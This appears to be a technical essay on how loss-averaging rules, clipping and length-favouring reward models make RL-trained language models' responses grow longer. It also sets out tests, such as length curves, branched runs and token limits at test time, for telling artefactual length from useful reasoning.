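Mao and colleagues propose Fair Sequence Policy Optimization (FSPO). In their RLOO runs, the upper limit on the ratio was 1.667. With this limit, their formula gives a clipping rate of about 59% for responses of 1,000 tokens and 87% for responses of 10,000. Actual rates are lower, because the upper limit stops only updates that raise a response's probability and the lower limit stops only those that reduce it.

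Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with a limit of 18,000 tokens. Under RLOO, responses later became very long, much of the added text was filler, and the reward levelled off. They suggest that clipping suppressed the penalties for long wrong answers. GSPO, which clips short responses more, had difficulty increasing length, particularly with the smaller model. Under FSPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses stayed at a moderate length.

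The explanation for RLOO is plausible but incomplete. Clipping also removes some of the reward for long right answers, so it favours length only if the lost penalties have a larger effect. Mao and colleagues tried RLOO with a much wider fixed limit, which didn't improve accuracy. They report the reward and validation curves for that run but not the response lengths, so the run doesn't show whether clipping caused the growth. They also used only one random seed for each method.

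Per-response averaging is unlikely to have caused the RLOO growth, because the listed settings average over pooled tokens and the written objective for RLOO has no length divisor. Changing the averaging rule would not remove the unequal clipping. A single update per batch would, but Mao and colleagues split each batch into four.

On AIME 2024, models trained with GRPO and GSPO had far more truncated answers than those trained with FSPO, but their untruncated answers were slightly shorter on average. Averaging only the untruncated answers would therefore have understated their length problem.

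### Reward models that prefer long answers

Before checkers for mathematics and code became common, developers relied mainly on reward models, which are networks trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers and then used to score new answers. If a reward model gives longer text higher scores, training will produce longer text under any averaging rule, so the increase isn't a length bias in the sense used here.

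Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that such preferences explained much of the apparent progress in this kind of training. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). To separate length from other improvements, they compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length.

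| Task | Mean length before | Mean length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two tasks, the two methods scored within a point or so of each other. The judges may have favoured long answers, but length can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave longer text than training on the length score, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

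Singhal and colleagues also tried to prevent the growth by changing PPO. Three of their changes kept WebGPT answers between 120 and 128 tokens, but the answers were still longer than before training and earned less reward than with ordinary PPO. One of the three removed overlong answers from the update, which reduced length because the reward model would have reinforced those answers. With a right-or-wrong checker, the same change could increase length, because it would remove penalties instead.

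The main cause was the reward model. Within a batch, its scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. Balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data eliminated this correlation on two of the three tasks, but also made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. On WebGPT its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues, which also found that reward models and preference datasets often favoured longer responses. Where such a preference exists, reward and length should rise together, even if independent judges comparing answers of equal length see little improvement.

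A program that only checks the final answer does not reward responses for their length. Yuan and colleagues therefore ruled out the reward as the cause when their model's responses collapsed in length, and looked for the problem in the advantages.

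## Telling the artefact from useful longer reasoning

Whether the loss function lengthened a model's responses is a separate question from whether the extra text is useful. Text that the length bias produced may still include a check that catches an error, and a model can ramble for reasons unrelated to the divisor.

Four tests help distinguish the artefact from useful longer reasoning. Reading the code and plotting length curves take little effort and can rule out some explanations. Continuing one run with two different divisors gives the strongest evidence about the cause. Limiting the number of tokens at test time shows whether the extra length is necessary. The last column lists how the result in the second column could arise without the bias.

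| Test | If the length bias caused the growth | If useful reasoning caused it | False positives for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the averaging code | The code divides each completion's loss by its own length | The code may use any rule | Answers to the same question barely differ in length, so the division has little effect |
| Plot right and wrong lengths for the same questions | Wrong answers lengthen relative to right ones while accuracy is flat | Right answers lengthen too, and accuracy rises | Training fixes short failures sooner than long ones |
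| Branch the run and change only the divisor | Wrong answers grow more in the branch that divides by length | Wrong answers grow about equally in both branches | The branches differ in step size or by chance |
| Limit the tokens at test time | Accuracy hardly falls | Accuracy falls | The test questions are too easy to need the extra text |

### Reading the averaging code

The name of an algorithm or a setting doesn't establish which average the code computes. In the typical PPO code that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a function called masked_mean averages the loss over all tokens except padding. This gives per-response averaging if the code applies the function to each response separately, and pooled-token averaging if the code applies it once to the whole batch.

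Training programs often split a batch into pieces to fit it in memory, which can also change how the loss is averaged. They compute a gradient for each piece and add the gradients up. If each piece holds one completion and the program divides by that piece's token count, a setting named token-mean produces per-response averaging.

A small numerical test shows how the loss is normalised more reliably than reading every line of the code. The test runs the full training step on two invented wrong completions, of 100 and 400 tokens, with the same advantage and a probability ratio of 1, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's log-probability. Under per-response averaging, a token in the shorter completion gets four times the gradient of a token in the longer one. If the two gradients are equal, extending the longer completion to 900 tokens halves every token's gradient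 under pooling and leaves it unchanged under a constant divisor. The test also detects the length exponent in GSPO, which a search for an averaging function would miss.

Per-response averaging can explain the growth only if the code divides by each completion's own length. If it does, the size of the effect depends on how much answers to the same question vary in length, which you can estimate from a single batch of samples.

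### Separate length curves for the same questions

To avoid distortion from a changing mix of questions, the trainer can sample the same questions at every checkpoint, perhaps 64 times each. The comparison should include only questions that have both right and wrong answers at every checkpoint. The trainer then averages the lengths of right and wrong answers separately within each question before averaging over questions.

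The ratio of wrong-answer length to right-answer length is more informative than the difference, because the difference grows even if every answer lengthens by the same factor. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* similarly accounts for this by dividing the difference in mean length, right minus wrong, by the overall mean.

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones even before this kind of training, as *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) also found on AIME problems, so the test is how the ratio of their lengths changes.

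The ratio of wrong-answer length to correct-answer length is best plotted alongside accuracy and the share of truncated answers. A rise in this ratio fits length bias better when accuracy is flat than when the model is still learning to solve new questions. If the truncated share is rising, the measured length of wrong answers understates their growth, because each truncated answer is recorded at the length limit.

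Even with the questions held fixed, the ratio can widen because the mix of wrong answers changes. Suppose that out of 100 answers to one question, 40 contain a slip and stop after 200 tokens, while 20 loop for 2,000 tokens. The wrong answers average 800 tokens. If training corrects 30 of the slips and none of the loops, the average rises to 1,400, although no kind of wrong answer has become longer. Per-response averaging would encourage this shift because it penalises short failures more per token. But slips may also be easier to correct than loops under any divisor, and one can't tell from the curves which explanation is right.

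When the code weights all tokens equally, the token count of Han and colleagues predicts growth in response length only if right answers are longer than wrong ones. If the same curves show responses growing while right answers are consistently shorter, the cause is probably something the count leaves out, such as clipping.

Average length alone is weak evidence about the divisor's effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescaled the reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. A steep, steady rise in length can therefore come from the reward.

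### The lengths of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers

An appendix by Liu and colleagues lists separate response lengths for R1-Zero, the model that started the debate. They gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained it from. The table shows the average lengths in characters.

| Answers | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
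| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |
| Ratio of wrong to right | 1.67 | 1.65 | |

The bias should make wrong answers longer relative to right ones, and make right answers shorter. Instead, both grew about eightfold, and the ratio of wrong to right length hardly changed. The difference in length widened from 418 characters to 3,241, as it would if every answer had become eight times as long. In the short GRPO run of *R²PO*, by contrast, the ratio rose slightly, from 1.33 to 1.39.

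The R1-Zero figures are good evidence that the bias was not the main cause of the growth in length, because the bias can't explain why right answers became eight times as long. They are much weaker evidence that the bias played no part. If better reasoning had made right answers eight times as long but wrong ones only six times as long, the bias could have caused the rest of the growth in wrong answers.

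The measurements use characters, which are an imperfect substitute for tokens because a token of ordinary prose usually covers more characters than a token of algebra. The averages also exclude truncated answers, because these could have ended up in any category if given more room. But truncated answers are the longest, and most of them would count as wrong in training. If, for example, a fifth of R1-Zero's wrong answers had run to a limit of 30,000 characters, including them would raise the average for wrong answers to about 12,600 characters and the ratio to 2.5. The base model may have had many truncated answers too, so excluding them could have hidden a change in either direction.

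The mix of questions also changed. R1-Zero solved most of the questions that the base model had got wrong, so its wrong answers came from harder questions than before, and more of its right answers were to hard questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because the questions are harder. In the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, training reduced the ratio from 2.64 to 2.33 without changing the length of any answer. A similar shift could have hidden a rising ratio within each question.

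Finally, DeepSeek's published formulas leave open whether its code divided by length at all. If it did not, a stable ratio is no surprise.

### Changing the divisor partway through a run

For this test, the trainer copies one checkpoint, including the optimiser state, and continues the run in two branches, one that keeps per-response averaging and one that divides by a constant instead. Everything else stays the same, including the division by the standard deviation and the order of the questions. The best time to branch is after the reward has levelled off, because the true policy gradient is then small and the bias should account for more of any further change.

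The value of the constant matters more here than in a run that uses it from the start. With PyTorch's default settings, AdamW's running estimate of gradient size covers roughly the last thousand steps. If the trainer sets the constant to the token limit and the average completion is a fifth of that length, the gradients suddenly shrink to about a fifth of their previous size, and the steps stay too small until the estimate catches up. The new branch would then change more slowly in every respect, which could look as if the constant had fixed the length growth. Setting the constant to the average completion length at the checkpoint mostly avoids this.

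The comparison should use the lengths of wrong answers to a fixed set of questions. Average length is a poor guide because LUSPO's responses grew longer even without the length divisor.

Wrong answers also may not get shorter after the switch to a constant divisor. In the earlier four-completion example, they averaged 278 tokens after training with per-response averaging. Training for the same amount again, with the same advantages, would raise the average to 304, while switching would keep it at 278. This difference in growth is the evidence for the bias, so wrong answers that stay long after the switch don't show that their extra text was useful.

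Each branch needs several random seeds, because runs with identical settings can end very differently. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes a run that failed after a sudden mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the sampling and training software. A restart with the same configuration finished normally.

The test can also miss a real bias. If nearly all wrong answers already reach the token limit, they can't grow in either branch, so the trainer would have to raise the limit in both.

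### Limiting the tokens at test time

Mu and colleagues used a lower token limit to compare training on right and wrong answers. The same limit can also be used to test whether a model needs its longer responses. They applied it to two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before and after ordinary GRPO training with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Model | Limit of 32,768 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens |
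|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, after training | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 55.3% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 54.4% | 51.7% |

The larger model gained 12 points at the lower token limit because it had learned to reach right answers in fewer tokens. Testing only at the high limit would make training seem to have had no effect.

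To test whether the growth in length was useful, one can compare an early checkpoint with a later, more verbose one at several response-length limits. If the later checkpoint is more accurate than the early one only when it has room for longer responses, the extra length may be helping. If it is as accurate under the old limit as under higher ones, its correct answers didn't need the extra length. Length bias should produce the second result, because it mainly lengthens answers that are wrong anyway.

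Accuracy can fall under the limit even when the extra text is useless, because a model that pads its reasoning before stating the answer has the answer cut off along with the padding. To check for this, one can stop the reasoning at the limit and prompt the model to answer immediately. If accuracy recovers, the model already had enough text to answer.

Raising the limit can also help show whether truncated answers only needed more room. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* raised it from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for versions of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The share of truncated answers barely changed, so most of the answers that overran the first limit also overran the second, probably because the model was stuck.

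Training the model to be brief is a more demanding test. Mu and colleagues continued training DeepScaler with a reward that favoured shorter correct answers on questions it solved at least 75% of the time. Its average response over four mathematics benchmarks fell by 26%, from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, with little loss of accuracy. Lowering the token limit in training to 8,192 without this reward shortened responses by only 6%. So the model could do without about a quarter of its text, at least after retraining. The result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected the checkpoint with the shortest responses among those that lost no more than one point on a validation set.

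### When accuracy stays flat

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives the best evidence both for and against the view that added text is useless if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Its models differed in average response length because the researchers trained them with length penalties of different strengths.

Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best Qwen3-4B-Base model trained with a length penalty scored 24.7% with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the model trained without one scored 19.5% with responses of more than 12,000 tokens. Both were trained with pooled-token averaging, so accuracy can fall as responses lengthen even when the loss doesn't divide by each response's own length.

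When many answers are sampled for each question, the most frequent one is called the mode, and mode accuracy is the share of questions for which the mode is right. In most settings, mode accuracy kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell.

An invented example with two questions shows how both can happen.

| Model | Question A, right | Question B, right | Question B, most common wrong answer | Average accuracy | Questions with the right mode |
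|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses | 95% | 30% | 60% | 62.5% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer responses | 70% | 40% | 10% | 55% | 2 of 2 |

The longer responses are less reliable on question A. On question B, they replace one common wrong answer with many rare ones, so the right answer becomes the most frequent. A curve of average accuracy shows only the drop in accuracy, not this improvement on question B.

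Whether this gain is worth having depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks for one answer is better off with the shorter responses. Someone who takes a vote over many answers may prefer the longer ones, but should compare the two using the same total number of tokens. In the paper, every model generated 64 samples per AIME problem, so with the tokens the 12,000-token version used, the 6,600-token version could have voted over nearly twice as many answers. More votes help when the right answer is narrowly ahead, but not on a question like B, where the shorter model's most common answer is wrong.

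Whether longer responses appear useful also depends on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose with length over almost the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The longest responses of Qwen3-4B-Base came with higher accuracy there, although they had looked wasteful on AIME 2024.

### Self-reflection and accuracy

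DeepSeek cited reflection and the word "wait" as signs that R1-Zero was using its longer responses well. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote such passages before reinforcement learning, though R1-Zero did so more often. To check whether reflection went with accuracy in R1-Zero, they chose questions that had produced at least one self-reflective answer in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective answers were no more accurate.

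Comparing answers to the same question rules out difficulty as an explanation. But it can't show how reflection affects accuracy, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly. Reflection could then correct some of these attempts and still be associated with lower accuracy overall.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied this on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and used GPT-4o to find places where a response abandoned one strategy for another. Across more than a million responses, only about 6% contained such a shift, and shifts didn't become more common with training. On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 14% of answers right when there was a shift and 33% when there was none. After they controlled for the problem and the sampling temperature, the difference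 fell from 18 points to 8. So more than half of the raw difference came from factors such as which problems prompted a shift.

They also asked the model to answer again with an added instruction to reconsider, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. If the model had only been guessing again, the two numbers should have been about equal. Reconsidering when instructed can therefore help a model even when its spontaneous changes of strategy are associated with failure. Counting words like "wait" measures neither reconsideration nor changes of strategy.

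### Which text affects the answer

A more direct approach is to find the point in a response after which the answer no longer changes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to mark every place where a response reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflections that followed left the answer unchanged. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

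A check that rarely changes the answer can still be useful. If it corrects the answer in 3% of responses and leaves the rest unchanged, it raises accuracy by three points. Whether that gain justifies using a third of the tokens depends on how serious an error would be.

Text that rarely changes an answer may also help a model learn. Kang and colleagues trained two models to imitate responses containing either one or six possible answers, with the same total number of tokens. The six-answer data raised accuracy by 4.05 points more than the one-answer data, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The training used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that such text has the same benefit in a GRPO run.

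In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how early in their reasoning DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settle on an answer. They interrupted the models partway through and made them answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions, both methods could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder, graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. Stopping once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. A test on easy questions would therefore make reasoning look much less useful than it is on hard ones.

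Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut responses off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. Gemma 4 reached that point after 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, so the amount of surplus text depended heavily on the model. The results exclude responses where the model could already answer without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence.

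They then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when the changes came after the jump and in 61% when they came before it. The two conditions weren't equivalent, however, because the model still had the intact reasoning from before the jump in the first condition but only the altered part in the second.

Two papers give other reasons for caution with such tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading finished reasoning may mostly copy an answer stated in the text, even if it needed the intermediate steps to produce that answer. Damaging a step then has little effect as long as the stated answer remains. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) failed to reproduce early prediction of the answer with a probe in a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, though its probe read only 64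 tokens at a time and was weaker than that of Boppana and colleagues. Just before the text mentioned an option that the model later rejected, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%. A probe may therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided.

Early stopping avoids part of this difficulty because it has to work without knowing the final answer. If a model can stop early on hard questions and stay as accurate, it didn't need the rest of the text for those answers. Applying the same test to both branches of a run could show whether the text that per-response averaging adds comes before or after the answer settles. The early-stopping experiments described here used finished models and didn't compare averaging rules.
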